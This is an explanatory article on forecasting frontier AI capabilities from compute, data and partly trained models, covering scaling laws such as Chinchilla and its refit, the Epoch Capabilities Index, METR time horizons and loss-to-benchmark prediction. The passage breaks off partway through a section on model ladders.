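# Forecasting AI developers' near-term capabilities from compute, data and partly trained models

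## What is being forecast, and from what

Near-term capability forecasting means predicting what a developer's AI models will be able to do in about three to eighteen months, based on the developer's current computing power, training data, unfinished training runs and stated plans. Developers are the companies and laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models. Forecasters care most about frontier models, those at or near the best general performance of their time, because there is no stronger model yet from which to infer what the next one will do.

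Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are a separate exercise. They cover years or decades, depend on a disputed definition, and can't be checked for a long time. A forecast over eighteen months has a narrower target, and much of what will decide the outcome already exists, sometimes including a partly trained model. People confuse the two kinds of forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extrapolated a single measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, on one family of tasks, in software. Many readers took the trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would come within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to that reading at length.

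### How a model is made

Producing a model starts with chips and electricity. A developer builds or rents data centres full of specialised processors. The number of processors, their speed and their running time determine the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used for a purpose such as a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The developer also gathers a very large amount of data and splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

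The developer then begins pretraining, the first and usually long stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. During this stage the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Suppose a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three successive places in a text. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If further training raises the 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity, because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, as if the model were choosing each time between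 roughly two equally likely tokens.

A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on. OpenAI reports loss on its own internal code, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its models in 2026. These figures cannot be compared with another developer's loss on different text.

A pretrained model is a predictor of text and little else. Post-training is everything the developer then does to it before release, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in the RL stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast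 a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on RL at all.

Release comes last, and the abilities a released model shows still depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra running time that someone uses to bring out what it can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards everything after pretraining as eliciting capabilities already latent in the model, though he concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the phases.

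### Putting different models on one scale

A downstream score is a model's result on a task or benchmark, as opposed to its loss. Single benchmarks are poor forecasting targets because models soon reach top scores on them. As Second Thoughts wrote in 2025, nobody could forecast benchmark scores for 2027 models when no one had yet built tests hard enough to challenge them. Most forecasts use one of two scales meant to avoid this problem.

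The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a composite of 41 benchmarks, stitched together wherever the same models have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI's inputs and results. It borrowed the statistics from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

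expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast the score moves on either side of that point. Epoch AI illustrates it with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 and different slopes:

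| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A forecast that ECI will rise by five points can mean a gain of ten percentage points on one test and twenty-four on another. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so a forecaster can convert a predicted ECI into predicted scores.

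Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval is relative to those two. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the bottom or top of the range do little to distinguish models. The fit does not use release dates or compute figures, so forecasters can look for a relation between ECI and compute knowing that the method did not assume one.

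A single overall score hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

The time horizon is measured in more concrete units. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longer tasks, speeding up a piece of trading software thirtyfold, takes eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, over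 more than 800 attempts. Then they had 13 models try the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve of success against human time for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is roughly one-fifth as long.

The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In an example from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

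The method also needs tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

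### From chips to a release date

Forecasting what the public will be able to use, based on what a developer has, requires four inferences, each of which introduces its own kind of error. The first is from compute and data to loss, the second from loss to a downstream score, the third from the score to real ability, and the fourth from ability to a release date.

Developers predict loss from compute with a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that gives loss, or a score, as a function of compute, model size or data. The prediction can be wrong if the new run is far larger than the runs used to fit the formula, or if the developer has since found better methods. To account for better methods, forecasters use effective compute, the amount an older method would have needed for the same result. Outsiders may also have the wrong compute figure, in which case even a perfect formula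 would give them the wrong loss. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark as a surprise to the industry in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

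Predicting scores from loss is harder. Loss is an average over a whole body of text, and it can fall smoothly while a particular ability stays near zero and then rises sharply in larger models, a pattern researchers call emergence. In the OpenAI post, Pachocki argues for using loss as a shared measure across the industry, but says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He writes of the next stretch of progress, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", though he expects them to be transformative. Post-training adds a separate error, because a model that learns to write out its reasoning before answering becomes far more capable with no change in its loss.

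A model's score can differ from its real ability because of measurement noise, as with Opus 4.6, and because weak elicitation makes the model look less able than it is. But most of the argument is about how closely test tasks resemble real work. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix issues in METR's code, so "human time" depends heavily on who does the task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from such flaws, and from what he considers a small and biased sample of human testers, that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark.

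METR found similar trends over time on its messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that the gap between its tasks and real work affects the level of measured performance more than the direction of the trend. But METR did not rule out slower progress on real software engineering work, and a model's time horizon is of limited use for predicting whether it can do a particular job next year.

A model's release date depends on the developer's decisions and schedule, and a developer can keep a finished model unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026; none was public in early November. A forecast therefore has to state whether it concerns the best model a developer has or the best one it sells, since the answers can differ by months.

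Forecasters can skip some steps. For example, they can fit benchmark scores directly to compute, or just to calendar time, without using a loss figure. The errors from the skipped steps still affect the forecast, but they are harder to tell apart.

### Who makes the forecast, and who needs it

The developer has the most information about its own models because it has the results of its small experiments, the loss of a run in progress, its checkpoints and its plans for post-training. It knows much less about its rivals.

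An evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show, which varies widely. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks for its capability tests; Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. That autumn METR also completed an eleven-week investigation inside the company. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: metrics on pretraining and RL, training compute, benchmark results for unreleased models (including the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI), forecasts of a future model's metrics, and about 15 interviews with staff. The public saw far less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that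 the evaluators had found most informative, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Outsiders rely on indirect evidence, such as the chip sales, data-centre capacity, company spending and database of over 3,700 models that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* brings together. Epoch AI could estimate from such material that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This total does not show how much went into any one training run rather than into experiments or serving customers.

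Developers need forecasts because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development. Measuring the speedup only after it happens may leave too little time to put these safeguards in place. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

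Evaluators have a related problem, because someone has to write a forty-hour task, check it and time people on it before a model arrives that can do it. METR has trouble measuring models above 16 hours because they reached that level before suitable tests were ready. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

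Governments are mostly in the same position as other outsiders. McCandlish acknowledged, in a statement carried in full by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that policy makers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers them three regular figures, including how the company divides its compute.

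## Predicting a model's loss from its compute and data

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it first trains many small models, fits a formula to their losses, and extrapolates to the planned size. Developers use these formulas, called scaling laws, mainly to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of compute, but they also use them to forecast the final loss.

Compute can go into two things. The developer can build a model with more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, or it can train the model on more tokens. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C in FLOP is roughly

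C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two of them, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them then at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute, allocated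 optimally, reduced it by about 11%. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference, so a forecaster could ignore most of the details of a model's design.

The same fits implied that developers should use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach in building models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

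Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the whole budget. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. Extending the trend in best size across the nine budgets gives the best size for a budget larger than any yet used. All three methods indicated that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

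They then tested the result by training a full-size model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion training tokens and about as much compute as Gopher. It outperformed Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. They also compared the 2020 fit with the new one directly in a smaller test, using 10^21 FLOP. The optimal size for that much compute was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 fit and 2.86 billion under the new one. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

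Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data. If the schedule runs to 130 billion tokens, the loss a quarter of the way through is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop there, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Using these intermediate losses made training on less data look worse than it was, which skewed the estimate of how model size and data should grow. Kaplan and colleagues' models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that the 2020 fit used the early part of many training runs instead of finished ones. Although the 2020 curves were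 smooth across more than six orders of magnitude, they led developers to build models with the wrong balance of size and data.

### The formula, with numbers

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to the final losses of all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of the finished model. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

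The team fitted the five constants by starting from a guess, comparing the formula's predicted loss for every run with the real loss on a logarithmic scale, and adjusting the constants to reduce the total mismatch. They repeated this from a grid of starting points and kept the best result. They measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which gives less weight to very large errors, so that a few bad runs would not distort the fit. Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

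Chinchilla's training compute by the shortcut is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the penalty for size is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the penalty for data is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Gopher, which had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, has penalties of 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data, and a predicted loss of 1.99.

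If Chinchilla had ten times the compute and the increase were split evenly between parameters and data, N and D would each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would fall to 0.056 and 0.118. The loss would fall by 0.07 to about 1.86, most of which is the floor.

### How far a refit moves the answer

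These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss (to within about 0.01) from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same formula to the other 240. Their floor was 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the data exponent was 0.37 instead of 0.28.

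The original team confirmed that their software had averaged the mismatches over the runs instead of summing them, which made the search for the best constants stop too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data penalty, by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

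Putting four training runs through both versions of the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters and tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion, 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 910 billion, 18 trillion | 10^26 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

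The first row uses the largest of the DeepMind team's nine compute budgets, and there the two versions differ by only 0.02. At 10^26 FLOP they differ by almost 0.08, mainly because their floors differ. With the refitted constants, no run, however large, could reach a loss of 1.80.

At a loss of 1.9, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 to 0.07. A forecast that is off by 0.04 is therefore equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of three to five, even though the error is only 2% of the loss. It is more informative to compare the error with the improvement expected from the extra compute, because percentage errors in loss make a forecast look better than it is.

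The refit also settled a contradiction over how to divide compute between parameters and data. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team's other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The refitted constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows only if α and β are about equal. The refit puts them at 0.35 and 0.37, but these estimates are somewhat uncertain, and the effect of a slight difference adds up over several orders of magnitude of compute. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

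Many developers no longer aim for the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, because it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to serve. For example, a model of 20 billion parameters trained on 4.9 trillion tokens uses as much training compute as Chinchilla but costs less than a third as much per token to run. Its predicted loss is 1.99 with the refitted constants, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. With the original constants, its predicted loss is 1.93, slightly lower than Chinchilla's. An outsider who knows only the total compute of a run can't tell which of these models the developer built.

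### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. This is a simpler version of the Chinchilla formula. If model size and data grow in proportion to each other, the two Chinchilla penalties shrink as C^−0.17 and C^−0.14, which are close enough for a single term to approximate both.

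OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. It measured the loss on a dataset made from its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the fitted law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and in its chart GPT-4's loss falls on the line drawn through those of the smaller models.

The GPT-4 technical report gives no figure for the error in its forecast of the model's loss. It also withholds GPT-4's size, compute and training data, citing competition and safety, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Outsiders therefore can't redo the forecast or work out how much compute a small error in the predicted loss would correspond to. The forecast is also a single success, which OpenAI chose to publish. It does show that a developer can extend a loss curve by a factor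 of ten thousand in compute and predict the final loss closely, at least when nothing else about the method changes.

A run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI put a lot of engineering into training software that behaved the same way at every scale. That software made the loss forecast possible and contributed to its accuracy, so a developer whose small runs are less well tuned should not expect the same accuracy. OpenAI also used small models to forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems, which requires a further step from loss to score.

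### Data as an input

In the formula, D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. A page of a physics textbook counts as much as a page of advertisements, and training on a page for the fourth time counts as much as training on it for the first.

This does little harm for some purposes. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on a web collection called C4 and on computer code from GitHub, and both times found that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates as compute increases. They took this to mean that the result does not depend on the dataset, as long as the model goes through the data no more than once. The loss itself does depend on the dataset, because the floor and the penalties are specific to the text they were estimated from.

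The supply of text limits how far developers can extend the curve. At 20 tokens per parameter, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On the central estimate, the 10^28 FLOP run would use more than half of the stock. Developers would reach that point with less compute if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of data.

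Developers can train on the same text more than once, and they already do this with the parts they value. Chinchilla's training data was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Training covered about a fifth of the news collection and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) adapts the Chinchilla formula to cases where text is scarce. The researchers first fitted the original formula to training runs on C4. With their constants, the optimal model for Gopher's compute budget has 70 billion parameters. With DeepMind's constants, which were fitted to runs on a different collection of text, it has 40 billion. The gap probably comes from error in DeepMind's fit rather than from the difference in text, because Epoch AI's refit of the DeepMind runs also implies about 70 billion. The researchers then trained models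 on repeated text. Up to about four passes, repeated tokens reduced the loss almost as well as new ones would have. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. A forecaster who enters the total number of tokens, including repeats, as D will therefore predict too low a loss for a developer that has run short of text.

Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. So two developers with the same compute may have good reasons to build models of different sizes, and a formula fitted to one developer's data will be somewhat wrong for the other.

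Synthetic data, which is text written by a model to train other models, removes the limit on the number of tokens, but the formula has no term for it. A trillion synthetic tokens may be worth close to a trillion new ones, or much less if they mostly restate text already in the training data. The developer can measure the difference by training small models on the new mixture and fitting the curve again. Outsiders usually don't know the share of synthetic text or the new fit.

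### Whether small runs pick the right data

Developers also use small models to choose their training data, assuming that the dataset that works best for a small model will work best for a large one. Testing that assumption is expensive because it requires training the large model on the rejected datasets too. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 data recipes, some of which differed in their sources, while others left out code or Reddit pages, or kept only the top 10% of documents as ranked by a quality filter. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all.

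They then compared the recipes in pairs, checking whether the one whose models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters. With small models of 150 million parameters, the same recipe won at both sizes in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, so the small runs pointed to the wrong recipe in about 60 of them. Each small run used around 2% of the compute of the large run it stood in for.

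The team also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and extending it to the large one. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. This is surprising, because a recipe can be behind at small sizes and ahead at the large one, and only a method that follows the trend could predict that. Magnusson and colleagues did observe trends that crossed, but they found real crossings hard to separate from noise. For some recipes, the scores of repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points, and a fitted curve extends that noise along with the trend.

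Some tests were much easier to predict than others. Models that used a hundred-thousandth of the target compute were enough to predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions that beat guessing came from partly trained versions of the target models. Recording how much probability the small model gave to the right answer, and not just whether it ranked that answer first, often improved predictions. On two coding tests, this raised the share of correct predictions from close to chance to about 80%, but it made no difference on two mathematics tests.

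DataDecide's largest runs used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is more than 100,000 times larger. Developers run their small tests at larger scales than the DataDecide team could, but they also have to extrapolate further. Picking the better dataset 80 per cent of the time is useful for a developer who makes dozens of such choices and can tolerate some mistakes. That rate is weak evidence about whether one particular dataset will give a frontier model the advantage its developer expects.

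### Predicting one loss from another

A developer that changes its training data doesn't have to start again from nothing. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a way to translate a scaling law from one dataset to another. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of them all code and others with almost none, using between 2 × 10^17 and 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP per model. They then paired models of the same size that had read the same number of tokens from different datasets. The two losses followed a simple relation:

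L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and the new dataset, E₀ and E₁ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1 and K is 0.55, the lowest value the team found, the new loss falls by 0.055 when the old loss falls by 0.1. The exponent κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13 for all pairs, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The pair with the extreme values included the SmolLM Corpus, which is partly synthetic, so the relation can hold for at least some synthetic text.

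Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the relation by training one larger model on each dataset, with about 20 times the compute of any run in the fit. The curves predicted these models' losses well. With as few as eight models trained on a new dataset, the translation gave better forecasts than a scaling law fitted to those eight alone.

Researchers have also measured a single model's loss on text unlike its training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on text like the training data. A later, wider comparison found this to be too simple. When the training data contained little or no code, further improvement on ordinary text brought less and less improvement on code. According to the fitted curve, even with unlimited size and data, such a model would do much worse on code than one trained on it directly. On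 multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the loss on the correct answers often fell faster as the training loss approached its minimum.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what makes these curves shift by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints and varying one feature of training at a time. Changing the training data greatly shifted the relation between general loss and loss on test questions, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, made only a minor difference. Replacing the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also made only a minor difference. Model size and the details of the training procedure had almost no effect. The models the team trained for the study were small, at around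 420 million parameters, although it also used some larger public ones.

If the finding holds for frontier models, two models trained on the same data to the same loss, whatever their design, should do about equally well on the same test questions. Two developers with different data can reach the same loss and have models with different strengths, so comparing losses across companies would be misleading even if everyone measured them on the same text. But a single developer can make its architecture more efficient and still use its old curve from loss to test loss, as long as its data stays the same.

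### When loss forecasts fail

A model's design affects the curve from compute to loss much more than the curve from one loss to another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a fit of the Chinchilla formula to diffusion models, which fill in many missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar to those for ordinary models, but the best use of the same compute was to train a correspondingly smaller network on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. A forecaster who reused the constants for ordinary models would be right about the general shape of the curve but wrong about where any particular model lies on it. A less drastic change in design can also cause errors. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 6ND greatly overstates the compute if N is the total number of parameters.

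Badly tuned small runs distort the curve used to predict a larger run's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a learning-rate schedule more than about 25% too long for the run makes the final loss clearly worse. The forecast will be too pessimistic if the small runs have this problem and the large one doesn't, and too optimistic if a setting suits the small models but not the large one. The second error is harder to catch because it doesn't show up in the small runs.

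Fitting to a narrow range of sizes is another common cause of failure. When the same team drew separate lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, they got three different slopes, and they left the curvature for later work to explain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) measures the effect of a narrow range using the original Chinchilla runs. The formula describes the data well when fitted to all the runs, but does worse when fitted to those that used less compute and tested on those that used more. The error grows as the gap in compute widens.

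*Skaling* (2026) reports the same weakness and proposes a formula in which the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. The 2020 formula had this dependence, but the Chinchilla formula removed it by adding separate penalties for size and data. On one full grid of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and the new formula was hardly better at that distance. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the new formula's error far outside the range was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. Much of the difference between good and bad forecasts may therefore come from which small training runs the developer chooses.

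The floor is the hardest constant to estimate. Small models' losses are far above it, so they barely constrain its value, and a slightly higher floor with a slightly steeper curve fits them almost as well. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted all 245 runs instead of leaving out five outliers, the estimated floor rose from 1.82 to 1.89. That increase is about as large as the reduction in loss that the original constants give for ten times Chinchilla's compute.

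## From loss to benchmark scores

A developer that has forecast its next model's loss still doesn't know how many exam questions the model will answer correctly, or how many of the programs it writes will run. To forecast these scores, developers usually use their small models again, first to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, and then to convert that loss into an accuracy.

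### The two-step method

One question in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, describes a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog trying to avoid a bath. The model must choose among four continuations, and the right one is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. To measure the task loss, a researcher feeds in the description followed by the right continuation and records the probability the model gives to the continuation. The task loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, adjusted for the continuation's length and averaged over all the questions.

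In the first step, the forecaster fits a curve to the small models' task losses and extends it to the large model's compute, much as for pretraining loss. In the second step, the forecaster plots each small model's accuracy against its task loss and fits an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the task loss, b is roughly the accuracy from guessing, and a is how far accuracy can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway through that rise. The steepness, k, is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

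Suppose a benchmark has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and suppose L₀ = 0.8 and k = −8. Lowering the loss from 1.2 to 1.1 raises accuracy from 28% to 31%, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 62.5% to 77%. An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss therefore changes the predicted accuracy by 3 points near the bottom of the curve and 14 points in the middle.

Meta used this method for Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and fitted a straight line to their task losses as compute grew. To fit the S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy, Meta added older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small models but with different data and a different tokenizer. It then forecast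 the large model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gives no figure for the error.

Llama 3 405B used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run, but only the first step had to extrapolate that far. Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to the Llama 2 models, which were stronger than the small runs. A developer without an older family of models would have to extrapolate that curve too. Meta also showed the result for only one benchmark.

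*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on eight benchmarks. It predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models and training data. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The predictions came from a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two OLMo 2 models.

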